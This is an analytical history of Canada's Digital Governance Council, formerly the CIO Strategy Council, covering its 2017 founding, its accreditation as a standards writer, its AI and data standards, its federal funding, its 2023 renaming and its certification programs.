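# The Digital Governance Council of Canada: founding, growth and renaming

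## The founding of the CIO Strategy Council, 2017 to 2018

The Digital Governance Council is a Canadian not-for-profit that brings together executives from government, business and the non-profit sector. It writes national standards for digital technology through a division, the Digital Governance Standards Institute, and certifies organizations that meet such standards. It began in 2017 as the CIO Strategy Council, a forum for chief information officers, and took its present name in January 2023.

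This description of the Council's work comes from its own charter, which accompanied the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Request for Recognition as a Standard Setter* (2024), an application to a US financial regulator. Much of the evidence on the early years also comes from the Council, either in statements by its officers or in reports by journalists who had interviewed them.

### Standards, accreditation and certification

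A chief information officer (CIO) is the executive responsible for an organization's information technology. The CIO of the Government of Canada has an unusually broad role. According to ICA's speaker biography *Alex Benay*, the CIO's branch gives direction on information management, technology, security, privacy and access to information across the federal government.

A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements for a product, a service or a way of working. Most standards are voluntary, meaning that government does not enforce them, but the Digital Governance Standards Institute lists several ways one can become binding in practice. A regulation may incorporate it by reference, a buyer may write it into a contract, a customer may ask for a certificate, or a product may have to follow it to work with other products. The Council cannot turn a standard into law, so the effect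 of the standards it publishes depends heavily on whether regulators and buyers adopt them.

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) oversees the national standardization system. It is separate from the CIO Strategy Council and is a federal Crown corporation, a company owned by the state. Its governing act directs it to promote voluntary standardization where the law does not already provide for it, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *We oversee Canada’s standardization system*. The SCC accredits other organizations to write standards. The accreditation covers their process, meaning how they choose topics, who may take part and how they settle disagreements. An accredited organization can then draft a standard and submit it to the SCC for approval as a National Standard of Canada. The CIO Strategy Council submitted a standard on protecting digital assets in May 2020, according to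 IT World Canada's *CIO Strategy Council director says its new standards needed*.

A technical committee does the drafting. Under the Institute's present rules, anyone with an interest may join one for free. A draft reaches "consensus" and passes when more than half of the committee's participants vote for it, at least two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour, and no more than a quarter are against. A committee of 40 could therefore adopt a draft by 21 votes to 7, but not by 21 to 8. (The two-thirds test matters only if abstentions count as votes cast; otherwise the limit on negative votes is stricter.) The committee must also respond to public comments and explain to each dissenting voter why it rejected their objection.

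In 2017 the new CIO Strategy Council neither wrote standards nor certified organizations against them. Today, as the Digital Governance Council, it assesses and certifies organizations against standards that the Institute writes. Conformity assessment means checking whether an organization, product or service meets a standard, and certification is a form of it in which the assessor vouches for the result. This checking is needed because a published standard doesn't show how any particular organization behaves.

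### The founders and the date

Alex Benay became the federal government's CIO in April 2017, with a mandate to move government toward digital ways of working. He had run the corporation that operates three national museums, and before that he was a vice-president at the software company OpenText. Within about six months of his appointment, he had helped start the CIO Strategy Council.

His partner was Jim Balsillie, whom local reporters called a founder or co-founder of BlackBerry. According to meadowlakeNOW's *Jim Balsillie warns of ‘surveillance capitalism’ by Facebook and Google* (2018), he had been chairman and co-chief executive of Research in Motion, which made the BlackBerry phone. By 2018 he was publicly advocating tighter rules on data, and in May of that year he urged members of Parliament to adopt strict privacy rules similar to the European Union's.

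The idea seems to have been mostly Benay's. Jenna Sudds, the Council's first executive director, called him the "visionary" of the initiative when she spoke to the Ottawa Business Journal in 2017. But IT World Canada's *5 lessons from new technology leaders*, from autumn 2018, and an undated National Arts Centre biography of Benay describe the two men as co-founders. They also served as co-chairs, one from the public service and one from business.

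The usual founding date of 2017 is accurate at least for the start of the Council's work. The Ottawa Business Journal reported on the "new national organization" on October 20, 2017, and by then the Council had two designated co-chairs, an executive director and roughly 20 members. If Benay began the project as federal CIO, it took shape between April and October.

The date of legal incorporation is not established. Neither the 2024 charter nor the announcement of the new name, the Digital Governance Council's *Canada's digital governance organization strengthens trust in digital economy* (2023), gives a founding date. Lowey (2020), in *New national standard for data governance published*, called the Council an "Ottawa-based not-for-profit corporation", so it was incorporated by May 2020. Some later descriptions also make the Council seem newer than it was. In October 2019, a journalist still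 called it "newly-established" in Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019).

### The first members and their plans

The first members came from government, oil and gas, food manufacturing, banking and information technology. Sudds told the Ottawa Business Journal that she hoped to reach about 40 members. They were to meet every two months to compare practices, and had already named artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, and data privacy and protection among their priorities. Sudds was also concerned that the skills technology staff needed were changing quickly. Benay's National Arts Centre biography, written some years later, gives a membership of more than 70 CIOs, so the Council passed its first target at some point.

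Sudds said that, besides holding meetings, the Council would research emerging technologies for its members and advise on improving procurement policy. She also hoped to pilot technologies through the Build in Canada Innovation Program, a federal scheme for testing new products in government. The Council planned to set Canadian standards for information and communication technology (ICT) where none existed. Standards soon became its main work, but the newspaper's October 2017 account presented them as one plan among several.

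Sudds's own test was whether, in five years, member companies would be in a more solid position on digital transformation and the Canadian economy would be stronger as a result. She set no measure for either aim, and it is hard to see how anyone could trace a change in the national economy to a forum of a few dozen executives.

She also said that many countries had CIO strategy councils and that Canada, "shockingly", had lacked one, although Canada already had similar groups. The CIO Association of Canada (CIOCAN) dates from 2004 and also exists so that technology executives can meet, share practices and work on common problems. The Conference Board of Canada, a research organization, runs a peer network for them too, described in its *Council of Chief Information Officers*. The new Council differed from these groups in its plan to write standards and influence procurement, under the joint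 leadership of a senior federal official and a prominent businessman.

That arrangement was awkward because the official who set the federal government's technology direction was co-chairing a body that included technology firms and intended to advise on how governments buy technology. The 2024 charter requires the chairs to declare potential conflicts of interest. It is unknown whether a similar rule applied in 2017.

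### The case for a new body

The founders' first argument was that government and industry were working separately on shared problems. Benay told the Ottawa Business Journal's *Techopia Live* that the divisions between sectors are weaker than they were before digital technology. Banks and government departments, for example, both have to protect records from intruders and make their services usable by people with disabilities. Benay wanted influential people from across the country to agree on good practice in such areas so that Canada would not fall behind. He also thought the public sector could learn from banks and other businesses, which were already investing in artificial intelligence to automate their work while government lagged.

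Keith Jansa, who later succeeded Sudds, gave much the same reason in an interview, TheFutureEconomy.ca's *Standards Implementation*. He said the Council was created to "break down silos" between government and industry and between sectors. Companies hesitate to adopt a technology such as AI, he argued, when they cannot tell whether the public will accept it or whether new regulation will overtake it. Because regulation moves more slowly than technology, a standard that regulators, companies and civil society groups have agreed on can fill the gap in the meantime. He called this using standards "as a proxy to regulation". He also argued that if Canada did not set rules, others would set them for it.

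Jansa was speaking after the Council had begun serious work on standards, so the interview is better evidence of the Council's later argument than of its founders' thinking in 2017. One weakness in that argument is that a voluntary standard, unlike a regulation, binds only those who choose it or whose customers insist on it. A standard can stand in for regulation if large buyers, especially governments, make compliance a condition of purchase. On that reading, the Council's early interest in procurement fits well with its interest in standards, though Sudds presented them as separate items in 2017.

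The second argument concerned capacity. Girard (2018), who was not on the Council's staff, made it most fully in *Canada Needs Standards to Support Big Data Analytics*, a policy brief published that December, which said Canada had "virtually no institutional capacity" to develop ICT standards. Girard argued that organizations will not share their data without clear rules on consent, ownership, storage and protection, and that without shared data, big data analytics cannot grow into much of an industry. Meanwhile, the largest technology companies pull ahead because they have free access to the data that passes through their own platforms. Girard wrote that Canadian firms had for decades adapted to rules those companies set through US-led private consortia and open-source platforms, and that the same could now happen with big data.

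Girard named one exception to the lack of capacity, the "CIO Strategy Council Standards Consortium", which he dated to earlier in 2018. The Council's standards work thus started the year after the Council itself. He evidently did not think the consortium was enough, since the brief proposed a further body, a "standards collaborative", to draw up a roadmap of the standards that big data would require.

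Girard worked at the SCC from 2009 to 2018, later as vice-president for strategy, and contributed to the Council's own standards activities, according to the Wilson Center's *Michel Girard*. He was well informed, but he also had an interest in seeing such work expand. A later description of the Council suggests a shortage of specialized capacity rather than the near-total absence he claimed. When Global Government Forum reported in 2019 that the Council had won accreditation, it called the Council the only accredited body in Canada to focus exclusively on technology standards. Accredited bodies with a broader remit may therefore have written some technology standards as well.

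By then, the Council's staff were making a more political version of the case. On November 12, 2018, a few weeks before Girard's brief, Jansa (2018) discussed two recent controversies in an opinion article, *Feds face test in developing ethical standards for AI use*. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users, and Google had been found to track people who had switched tracking off. Jansa treated both as business models that exploited gaps in Canadian data law, rather than as privacy breaches. He urged action on technology standards to guide how AI and big data are used and who benefits. Girard was concerned that missing standards held Canadian industry back, while Jansa objected that missing rules left Canadians exposed. These concerns were compatible, but they could conflict once a committee had to decide how demanding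 a standard should be.

IT World Canada reported in autumn 2018 that the Council's members had discussed an ethical framework for AI at a meeting that year. Benay wanted such a framework to be the standard for AI services across the federal government, which was then drawing up a list of pre-approved AI suppliers. The Council's first national standard, published in 2019, also dealt with AI ethics.

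### From Sudds to Jansa

Before joining the Council, Sudds had been the first executive director of the Kanata North business association, which represents a large technology park in Ottawa, since 2013. She had previously spent twelve years as an economist in the federal government. Benay picked her for the new post. She told the Ottawa Business Journal that she had not been looking for a job and that an "unexpected phone call" had led to the move. Her term ran from November 2017 to November 2018, although she was already recruiting members in October 2017. In March 2018 she announced that she would run for Ottawa City Council, and she won a seat that October.

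Jansa had led a standardization strategy team at a Crown corporation, managed a trade association's standards programme and worked as a specialist for a standards development organization, according to FWD50's conference biography *Keith Jansa*. He joined the Council's leadership as vice-president of standards and innovation, then became acting executive director and then executive director.

The order of these steps is clearer than their dates. An undated author's note in the magazine Policy Options describes Jansa as acting executive director. Biographies from GCcollab, a federal collaboration site, and from the Canada School of Public Service say he led the design and "successful accreditation" of the Council's standards-setting process as vice-president. The SCC granted that accreditation in April 2019, five months after Sudds left. If the biographies are exact, Jansa was still vice-president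 that spring, perhaps while also acting as executive director. He was full executive director by May 2020, when both IT World Canada and Lowey used that title.

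## The Council becomes a writer of national standards, 2019 to 2022

In early 2019 the SCC accredited the CIO Strategy Council, which could then write National Standards of Canada. Global Government Forum dated the accreditation to April, but the Standards Council of Canada (2019) listed it in its annual report for the fiscal year 2018-19, which ended on March 31. The SCC may have made the decision in March and announced it in April.

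The Council was now one of 11 accredited organizations. According to the SCC's annual report, about a third of the 3,143 active standards from accredited bodies already covered electronics, information technology and telecommunications. Many of those were probably adopted international standards, which made up 65.3 percent of the national standards the SCC approved in the following fiscal year. The Council instead meant to draft new Canadian standards on how organizations use data and AI.

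### How a standard was made

Michel Girard, the former SCC vice-president who had argued for more Canadian capacity, outlined the usual steps for developing a standard in *The New Economy Series* (2020), a Canada School of Public Service webcast for federal employees. A standards organization evaluates a proposal, approves it and gives public notice that work is starting. A technical committee writes a draft, invites public comment and revises the text until it reaches consensus. Quality and procedural checks follow. The organization must reaffirm, revise or withdraw the published standard every five years.

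Jansa told an online group working on digital credentials that the Council's Standards Policy Committee approved new projects and passed them to a technical committee. He told IT World Canada that taking part was already free in May 2020. The finished standards were also free, so the Council could not earn money by selling them, as many standards bodies do, and had to find its income elsewhere.

Jansa also said in the webcast that the Council produced standards in "months, not years", but its record was more mixed. The first standard took about a year. By December 2019 the SCC had engaged the Council to write a cybersecurity standard for small firms, according to Electrical Industry's *New Standard in Development to Protect Canadian SMEs Against Cyberattacks* (2019). More than fifteen months later it was still a draft, open for public comment until April 1, 2021, according to the industry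 association TECHNATION.

### The standard on automated decision systems

The Council had published its first national standard, *Ethical design and use of automated decision systems* (CAN/CIOSC 101:2019), by October 8, 2019. More than 100 people contributed to it. Its stated purpose, as quoted in MobileSyrup's *CIO Strategy Council releases standards for artificial intelligence use*, was to set "minimum requirements in protecting human values and incorporating ethics" in such systems. The standard applied to companies, government bodies and not-for-profits.

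The committee kept the subject narrow. Jansa told IT World Canada's *Canada’s CIO Strategy Council publishes national AI standards* that the definitions had to be precise so that the standard would not spill over into other applications. It covers only AI that uses machine learning for automated decisions, according to the catalogue entry from the AI Standards Hub (2021). Machine learning means that software finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that a programmer has written out. A bank that refused loans with a hand-written points table would therefore fall outside the standard, even if its customers fared no better. (The catalogue gives October 1, 2021 as the publication date. It may describe a revised text, or the date may simply be wrong.)

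The most detailed account of the contents is IT World Canada's *Can standards help a CIO address AI/ML risks?*, in which the consultant Yogi Schulz described lists of detailed questions for designers and operators under five topics:

- a framework for managing risk
- ethics by design
- deployment
- monitoring and maintenance
- appeals and escalations of the system's decisions

The Council told Global Government Forum that the standard went beyond "aspirational principles" because an assessor could measure and test whether an organization conformed to it. The principles came largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In May 2019, the OECD had recommended that AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent and explainable, work safely and securely,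 and have someone accountable for it. The Council had begun drafting before then, so the committee must have either added these principles partway through or worked from earlier OECD drafts. The committee added a management process because, Jansa said, other countries had principles of openness and transparency, but nobody had defined how to achieve them.

The Council called the result a world first. Global Government Forum reported the full claim, that it was the first "consensus-based" standard on the responsible use of automated decision systems, and attributed it to the Council without confirming it. The federal government already had a rule on the same subject for its own departments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which took effect on April 1, 2019. The Council's document could still be the first "consensus-based" standard,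 in the sense that a committee from several sectors had agreed on it through a formal standards process.

### A lender's loan-screening tool

Suppose a lender wants to use machine learning to screen personal loan applications. To manage the risk, it would put an executive in charge of the tool and record who could be harmed, such as creditworthy people the tool wrongly refuses. It would also assess how the tool would likely affect different groups of applicants. Ethics by design would include checking the past lending decisions used to train the tool, because a tool trained on biased refusals would produce more of them.

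Before launch, the lender would decide how to tell applicants about the tool and which cases a loan officer must handle. The lender would monitor the tool for as long as it was in use. If the tool refused 20 percent of applicants in its first month and 32 percent six months later, staff would need to find out whether applicants' finances had worsened or the tool had become less reliable. A refused applicant could ask a person to reconsider, and if many appeals succeeded, staff would report the problem to the executive in charge.

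This example follows the standard's topics, not its exact wording. The AI Standards Hub describes the requirements as "principles-based" and says they allow for differences in an organization's size, complexity and risk, so a large bank and a ten-person lender could meet them in different ways. This flexibility also makes conformity harder to judge. An auditor can confirm that the lender tracks refusals and hears appeals, but a principles-based requirement is unlikely to settle whether 32 percent is too many.

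Early evidence of the standard's use came from the Council and its members. Philip Armstrong, global CIO of the insurer Great-West Life and a Council member, told Global Government Forum that the standard would provide "a common yardstick of integrity". Jansa later told Schulz that members and other organizations had found it helpful, but the article did not name them or describe any system changed as a result.

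### Third-party data and the Sidewalk Labs claim

In May 2020 the Council published CAN/CIOSC 100-2, on access to an organization's data by third parties, meaning outside organizations such as suppliers. Jansa had told TheFutureEconomy.ca that the committee was defining when an organization should grant or revoke such access, and with what privacy controls. The ten-page document covers organizational and risk management, access control, and confidentiality. Navdeep Bains, the federal industry minister, praised it in a statement that Lowey quoted.

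That same month, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, cancelled the "smart city" district it had planned for Toronto's waterfront with the public agency Waterfront Toronto, ending a well-known dispute over data. Jansa argued that standards like the Council's could have helped the two sides agree much faster on matters such as third-party access. He told Lowey that they would have helped resolve the privacy and security concerns around the project.

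According to IT World Canada, Waterfront Toronto's original request for proposals had almost nothing on third-party access to data and set no standards for bidders to meet. Sidewalk Labs later tried to calm public fears by proposing an "urban data trust", then dropped the idea after privacy experts objected. A ready-made standard would have given Waterfront Toronto requirements to include in its request from the start.

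However, Sidewalk Labs' chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, mainly blamed the company's departure on "unprecedented economic uncertainty" from the COVID-19 pandemic, which no data standard could have reduced. IT World Canada thought that several causes were probably at work. Jansa claimed only that a standard would have eased one part of the negotiations. Even that is doubtful, because access controls govern who may use data after it is collected, and would not have satisfied residents who objected to a private company collecting it at all.

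### Identity, health and cybersecurity

The Council wrote standards on more subjects after 2020. Its digital identity standard, CAN/CIOSC 103-1, set minimum requirements for services that issue or accept proof of a person's identity. The committee began reviewing it after only a year because the field was changing quickly, according to IT World Canada's *Canadian Digital Trust & Identity standard and others under review, comments invited*. A proposed second edition would cover organizations as well as people, the CIO Strategy Council announced.

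A companion standard for health care, CAN/CIOSC 103-2, set requirements for tying a patient's identity to digital credentials that give secure access to services, as the Council's director of standards explained in *An invitation to join the CIO Strategy Council’s standard-setting process* (MacNeil). The cybersecurity standard for small firms was to support CyberSecure Canada, a voluntary federal certification program. The standard's planned controls included automatic software updates, strong authentication, data backups and an incident response plan.

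By 2022 the Council had published or was drafting standards in more than a dozen areas, including open finance, procurement and agricultural blockchain. That June the CIO Strategy Council (2022) announced work on standards for vote tabulators and electronic poll books with an advisory committee set up by Ontario's chief electoral officer. A new technical committee, the Council's fourteenth by its numbering, would lead the drafting. Elections were far outside the shared concerns of chief information officers with which the Council began, and a voting standard would affect many people who had never heard of the Council.

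### Standards as a "proxy to regulation"

Jansa's "proxy" argument depended on organizations having a reason to follow standards. In the Canada School of Public Service webcast, he told federal employees that government could provide one by working with insurers to lower premiums for companies that complied, offering tax breaks, or awarding extra points to grant applicants that had adopted a standard. When buying technology, it could also give extra points to bidders that had adopted a standard, rather than making the standard mandatory.

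Jansa cited the federal list of pre-approved AI suppliers as evidence that such signals work. Companies on the list had told him that they drew interest from abroad before doing any work for the government. This suggests that government recognition has commercial value, but a supplier might not gain as much by announcing that it met a voluntary standard.

Benay told Global Government Forum that, ideally, banks and governments across Canada would refuse to buy technology that did not meet the standard. He said buyers who used the standard could be sure they were not getting a system that made decisions without its users' knowledge. He described the Council's planned standards on data and digital identity as a "first step toward regulation".

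Benay's assurance holds only if someone checks the supplier's claims. In late 2020, Canada was still working out how to do that for AI. The SCC had just begun a three-phase pilot. It would design a prototype program for assessing AI systems in the first phase and introduce a full-scale program only in the last. Until then, a buyer could accept the supplier's word, hire its own auditor or do without the system.

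In the webcast, Girard used garage door openers as an example of how well standards can work when products are checked against them. The openers had injured people and attracted hackers, and their standards body issued 11 versions of its standard in five years. Certification bodies were willing to retest products against each new version. The example supports Jansa's view that standards can keep up with technology better than regulation can, but it relied on a certification system, which did not yet exist for AI.

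Girard also warned his audience that "standards are not neutral". He said they reflect the views of the people who invest time and expertise in writing them, and that later editions rarely overturn the choices made in the first. He was urging regulators and companies to join committees, but his point is also relevant to the Council's claim to be open to everyone. Although participation is free, a bank can assign paid staff to months of committee work more easily than a tenants' group or a small charity can. If a voluntary standard then becomes the model for a law, its early drafters will have had an unusual amount of influence over that law.

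The SCC's representative said in the webcast that Canadian regulations already contained more than 5,000 references to standards. Jansa told Lowey that the Council wanted its work to inform policy and future regulation, but IT World Canada reported in May 2020 that it was unclear when, if ever, legislation would reflect the new standards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, by contrast, required departments to comply with its directive on automated decisions by April 1, 2020, whether or not they adopted CAN/CIOSC 101.

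### Members, fees and public money

The Council had about 20 members in October 2017 and 40 member organizations in 2019, according to IT World Canada's report on the AI standard. Benay's biography gives a figure of more than 70, but it counts CIOs and has no date, so it may not be comparable. Jansa's slides for the late 2020 webcast listed 11 federal members, and he said that federal bodies made up a third of the membership. If the list was complete, the Council had about 33 members, so it either had shrunk slightly since 2019 or was counting members differently.

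Members paid a fee to belong. The Public Service Commission of Canada, which oversees federal hiring, signed a $22,600 contract (all sums are in Canadian dollars) for one year's membership from February 2019, without competitive bidding, according to its *Contract Details*. The price is exactly $20,000 plus Ontario's 13 percent sales tax, so the annual fee was probably $20,000. If all 11 federal members paid the same, they brought in $220,000 a year, but it is not known whether they all did. The deputy head of the federal industry department also received a briefing note on the fee for a decision in December 2019, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Chief Information Officer Strategy Council (CIOSC) Corporate Membership Fee*, but the public listing gives no amount.

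Project grants were larger. Natural Resources Canada's *Strengthening Canada’s Energy Systems Against Cyber Threats* (2020) announced $818,000 in February 2020 for cybersecurity standards covering internet-connected industrial devices in the North American electricity sector. That was about a third of the funding program's $2.42 million budget. The Council was to produce the standards, methods for testing devices against them, and a public list of certified devices.

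The final size of this grant is unclear. Natural Resources Canada's *CIO Strategy Council*, an entry in the federal grants database, lists an agreement worth $640,939 after an amendment in July 2021, with an end date of May 2023. The department's list of completed investments, *Past Investments in Cyber Security and Critical Energy Infrastructure*, still shows $818,000, as part of a project worth $2,058,034. Neither record includes a reason for the difference of about $177,000.

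Two smaller agreements paid for teaching small and medium-sized businesses how to govern their use of AI. National Research Council Canada's *AI Governance* lists the first at $179,744, from April 2021 to March 2022. That agreement also paid for an online assessment service. National Research Council Canada's *AI Governance Education for SMEs* lists the second at $102,768, from April 2022 to April 2023. With the electricity project, the agreements totalled between $0.92 million and $1.1 million, depending on which figure for the larger grant is right.

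The federal government was therefore a member of the Council, a source of its income and the buyer best able to spread its standards. The SCC accredited the Council, engaged it to write the cybersecurity standard and would decide whether to approve the result. These overlapping roles make federal support weak evidence of wider demand for the Council's work, but they do not show that anyone acted improperly. Public bodies often pay for standards that the market would not produce.

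By October 2019 Benay had left government to become chief client officer of MindBridge Ai, an AI company, but he was still co-chair of the Council alongside Balsillie. Neither co-chair was then a serving public official, and Benay worked for a business in the field that the Council's new standard covered. Marc Brouillard, a federal technology official, later replaced Benay as the government co-chair, though the date is not established.

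## The 2023 renaming and the work that followed

On January 30, 2023, Keith Jansa and Jim Balsillie told a members' meeting that the CIO Strategy Council had become the Digital Governance Council. Jansa was now chief executive officer, and Balsillie, previously one of two co-chairs, was chair. In the Digital Governance Council's announcement (2023), Jansa credited the change to the members, who saw a "pressing need" to govern data and emerging technologies better and had called for a wider mandate. Balsillie said secure digital infrastructure would help Canadian businesses attract talent and compete in world markets.

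In the Digital Governance Council's *2023 Annual Report highlights*, Jansa more specifically traced the change to members' discussions about AI regulation emerging abroad and Canada's need for more capacity in conformity assessment. If a foreign law requires proof that an AI product meets certain rules, a Canadian exporter needs an assessor whose findings that country accepts, and may have to hire one abroad if Canada has none. Jansa named no particular law, but the European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time.

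The old name had also become too narrow. The Council was already writing standards for elections and health care, and its 2024 charter lets a member organization send any executive to meetings, not only its CIO.

### The four streams of work

The new mandate had four parts, which are described in the charter in the Digital Governance Standards Institute's 2024 application. The first is an executive forum, held at least four times a year and mainly in Toronto, at which members compare practices and signal which priorities they support. Second, the Council looks for partners and money to test new technologies through proofs of concept, which are small trials that show whether an idea works. The third part is writing standards, and the fourth is certifying organizations against them.

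Jenna Sudds had already planned meetings, pilots and standards in 2017, so certification was the new activity. It also gave the Council a service to sell, since its standards were free.

### The Institute and its independence

The standards work moved to a new division, the Digital Governance Standards Institute. Its first chair was Vanessa Vermette, a vice-president at the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal employees. Balsillie chaired the Council, so the leadership still paired a business leader with a senior public servant.

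The announcement called the Institute "independent of the Council" without explaining why, but certification is the likely reason. An organization that earns fees from assessments may want standards that many clients can pass, and it may assess paying clients too leniently. The Institute files its standards documents apart from its certification documents, citing an SCC requirement on the separation of management activities. That requirement implies that one organization may both develop standards and certify clients if it keeps the two activities separate.

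The Institute lists other safeguards in its application. It has "no authorities nor direct responsibilities" in certification. Anyone involved in drafting, including staff, must disclose a conflict of interest and withdraw from the discussion. Users, producers, government and general interests must each make up less than half of a technical committee. Someone who objects to a procedural decision can appeal within the Institute and then to the SCC, but an appeal of a technical decision can go no further than the committee that made it.

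The separation is weaker at the top. The two chairs together appoint both the Council's chief executive and the Institute's executive director. When a chair leaves, the chief executive appoints a successor in consultation with the remaining chair, so Jansa helps choose the people who oversee him. In May 2024 he chaired the Council's Impartiality Committee, which appeared beside the Certification Committee on the organization chart. This made the committee a weaker check, because he ran the organization selling the assessments.

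Paying members also have some influence over standards. They can take part in the Standards Policy Committee, which approves new projects and appoints the chairs of technical committees. Non-members must pay a separate fee to join the policy committee. They can help draft standards for free, but only after that committee has chosen the subject.

In May 2024, Darryl Kingston, the Institute's executive director, chaired 17 of its 19 active technical committees, and 14 of the 19 had no vice-chair. Because the chair judges whether a draft is ready for public review, he had a great deal of say over the pace of the work. The rules allow staff to chair committees, and the vacancies may only mean that volunteers were scarce.

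"Independent" therefore refers to a division of duties within a single organization. This division may protect drafters from day-to-day pressure by assessors, but the Institute has no leaders of its own. The SCC has accredited the Council's standards writing, but it is unclear whether any outside body has accredited its certification work.

### Certification in practice

The Digital Governance Council describes two "flagship" schemes, one for digital trust and one for digital credentials, and invites the public to contribute to both on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. A scheme sets out the requirements for an organization and how an assessor checks that it meets them. Digital credentials are electronic proofs, such as a licence on a phone, that a service can check without a paper original.

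PlaceSpeak, an online platform for consulting residents about local issues, is the one organization known by name to have passed the Digital Trust Conformity Assessment Program. Biometric Update's *Digital governance continues to firm up in Canada with new frameworks* (January 2024) reported that PlaceSpeak had taken part in the program's pilot. It was among the first organizations that the Council verified and gave its "Trustmark", a seal the holder can show to clients. The report relied on the Council's own release and did not name the standard PlaceSpeak had met or the other early participants.

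Since then the Council has mostly sold what it calls validation and verification. In conformity assessment, validation usually means checking whether a plan or intended use is sound, while verification means checking a claim about what has already happened. Both are narrower than a typical certification, which also includes follow-up checks. PlaceSpeak was verified, so the Council may not have certified anyone in the stricter sense.

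The CyberReady program for small and medium-sized businesses launched on February 6, 2025, according to Ip, P'ng and Ierullo, three lawyers at the firm Osler. The Digital Governance Council's *Validation and Verification* lists later versions for health care, defence suppliers, non-profits and AI. For defence suppliers, at least, the Council assesses clients against the first level of a federal cybersecurity program rather than its own division's text.

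The AI program does raise that problem. The Council offers "independent" reviews and audits against CAN/DGSI 101, the Institute's standard on AI ethics, for $250 to $750, according to its *AIReady Validation and Verification to CAN/DGSI 101*. Successful clients receive a statement and a Trustmark. A fee that small gives the Council little reason to pass any one client, but it can't pay for much scrutiny either. At $150 an hour, $750 would buy five hours of an assessor's time, which is enough to read a policy and question a manager but hardly enough to test a machine learning system.

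In October 2025, the Digital Governance Council reported that it had verified organizations at six times the previous year's rate. It did not give the total for either year with that claim, and it made the full annual report available only to members. The claim could therefore describe an increase from two verifications to twelve or from 200 to 1,200.

### A route to international standards

The Council gained a way to take its standards abroad in 2023, when it was approved as a submitter of "publicly available specifications" (PAS). These are finished documents from outside bodies that may be turned into international standards by JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). JTC 1 grants the approval, and Newberry (2023), in *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*,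 counted only 15 authorized submitters that October.

Approval lets a submitter skip the international drafting stage. National standards bodies still vote on each document under the same procedures as for any other ISO/IEC standard, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Industry*, and JTC 1 can't make changes that depart from the original text without the submitter's consent. More than 115 international standards have come through this route.

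In October 2025, ISO and IEC published a standard that the Institute had prepared as CAN/DGSI 100-9. Now numbered ISO/IEC 25642, *Information technology — Data governance — Data collaboration framework* is a free, six-page document on "zero-copy" integration, a way of building software without making a new copy of the data for each application. If a bank's mortgage and credit card systems each hold a copy of a customer's address, the bank must correct, protect and eventually delete both. Under the framework, both systems would use a single record, and one set of access rules would control who can see or change it.

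SecurityInfoWatch's *‘Zero-Copy Integration’ Innovation Framework published as National Standard of Canada* (2023) reported that the Council and a partner, the Data Collaboration Alliance, had announced the Canadian version on February 8, 2023. It became an international standard about two years and eight months later. The introduction to the ISO text also shows that a small group can approve a Canadian standard. The technical committee had more than 240 experts, but a balloting group of 12 approved the document: five producers, three users, two government or policy representatives and two from general interests. Under the Institute's current rules, nine votes in favour would have been enough if all 12 voted for or against.

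This success is evidence that national bodies abroad will accept the Institute's work. It concerns data management, however, and its scope expressly excludes how organizations use data, including in AI. None of the Institute's AI standards is known to have gone through the same process.

The Institute also sought recognition in the United States. In August 2024, it applied to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to be accepted as a standard setter for open banking, in which customers can direct their bank to share their financial data with another company. The outcome is not established.

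### A new AI standard for smaller organizations

The Institute replaced the general text of its AI standard with one written for smaller organizations. The Standards Council of Canada's *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations* (2024) lists the standard as CAN/DGSI 101:2025, published on December 31, 2024. The standard sets minimum requirements for companies, public bodies and not-for-profits that "typically have fewer than 500 employees".

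The 2019 standard on automated decision systems had no such focus on size. Both editions cover only AI that uses machine learning for automated decisions, but the second explicitly includes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It applies to tools an organization builds for itself and to tools it gets from others for internal use. Covering tools from others matters for small businesses because they are far more likely to subscribe to an AI service than to train a model.

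The reference to automated decisions leaves the standard's scope unclear for some uses of generative AI. The standard clearly applies if a 40-person accounting firm asks a chatbot to rank job applicants and then interviews only the top five, because the chatbot is helping to decide who gets a job. The published scope does not settle whether the standard also applies when the firm uses the same chatbot to tidy up the wording of a letter. The tool is still generative AI, but it is much harder to identify any automated decision.

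The standard is meant to help smaller organizations align with the OECD's AI principles, which had also shaped the 2019 edition, and with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive for federal departments. Its scope also lists the "NIST RMF", presumably the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing AI risks. A small firm that follows the standard would therefore be somewhat better prepared to deal with federal buyers and US customers, although alignment with a framework does not prove compliance with it.

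The new text appears to have replaced the old one. In July 2024, the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Have Your Say on the Ethical Use of AI* (2024) invited comments on a draft it called the "Second Edition" of CAN/DGSI 101. The following month, the Institute's list of published standards still gave that number to *Ethical Design and Use of Automated Decision Systems*, the 2019 title. A new edition under the same number normally supersedes the earlier one, and the timing fits the five-year review cycle. No separate notice withdrawing the 2019 edition is known.

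The draft title referred only to the "ethical use" of AI, but by publication this had become "ethical design and use". The committee therefore seems to have decided, during or after the public review, that smaller organizations also needed guidance on building systems.

Alex Benay had wanted banks and governments to insist on the 2019 standard, but the narrower audience leaves larger organizations with only a note that they "may also benefit" from a text written for smaller ones. The Institute has partly filled that gap with documents for particular sectors.

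### AI in research institutions

One of these is CAN/DGSI 128, on AI in research institutions. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's Ethical AI committee led the work. The Institute's *Navigating AI and ML Implementation Within Research Institutions* called for participants, arguing that debates about AI ethics had overlooked how universities, libraries and archives use the technology. A 60-day public review of the draft ended on May 19, 2025, according to the Institute's *Public Review Open*.

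The draft standard has since been released as CAN/DGSI 128:2025, according to Lexpert's *First-of-its-kind standard on AI and machine learning in research*, though the exact date is not established. It covers institutional work, such as cataloguing and digitizing collections, and research, such as data analysis. Matthew da Mota of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, chaired the drafting team and said the standard would especially help smaller institutions begin to adopt AI safely.

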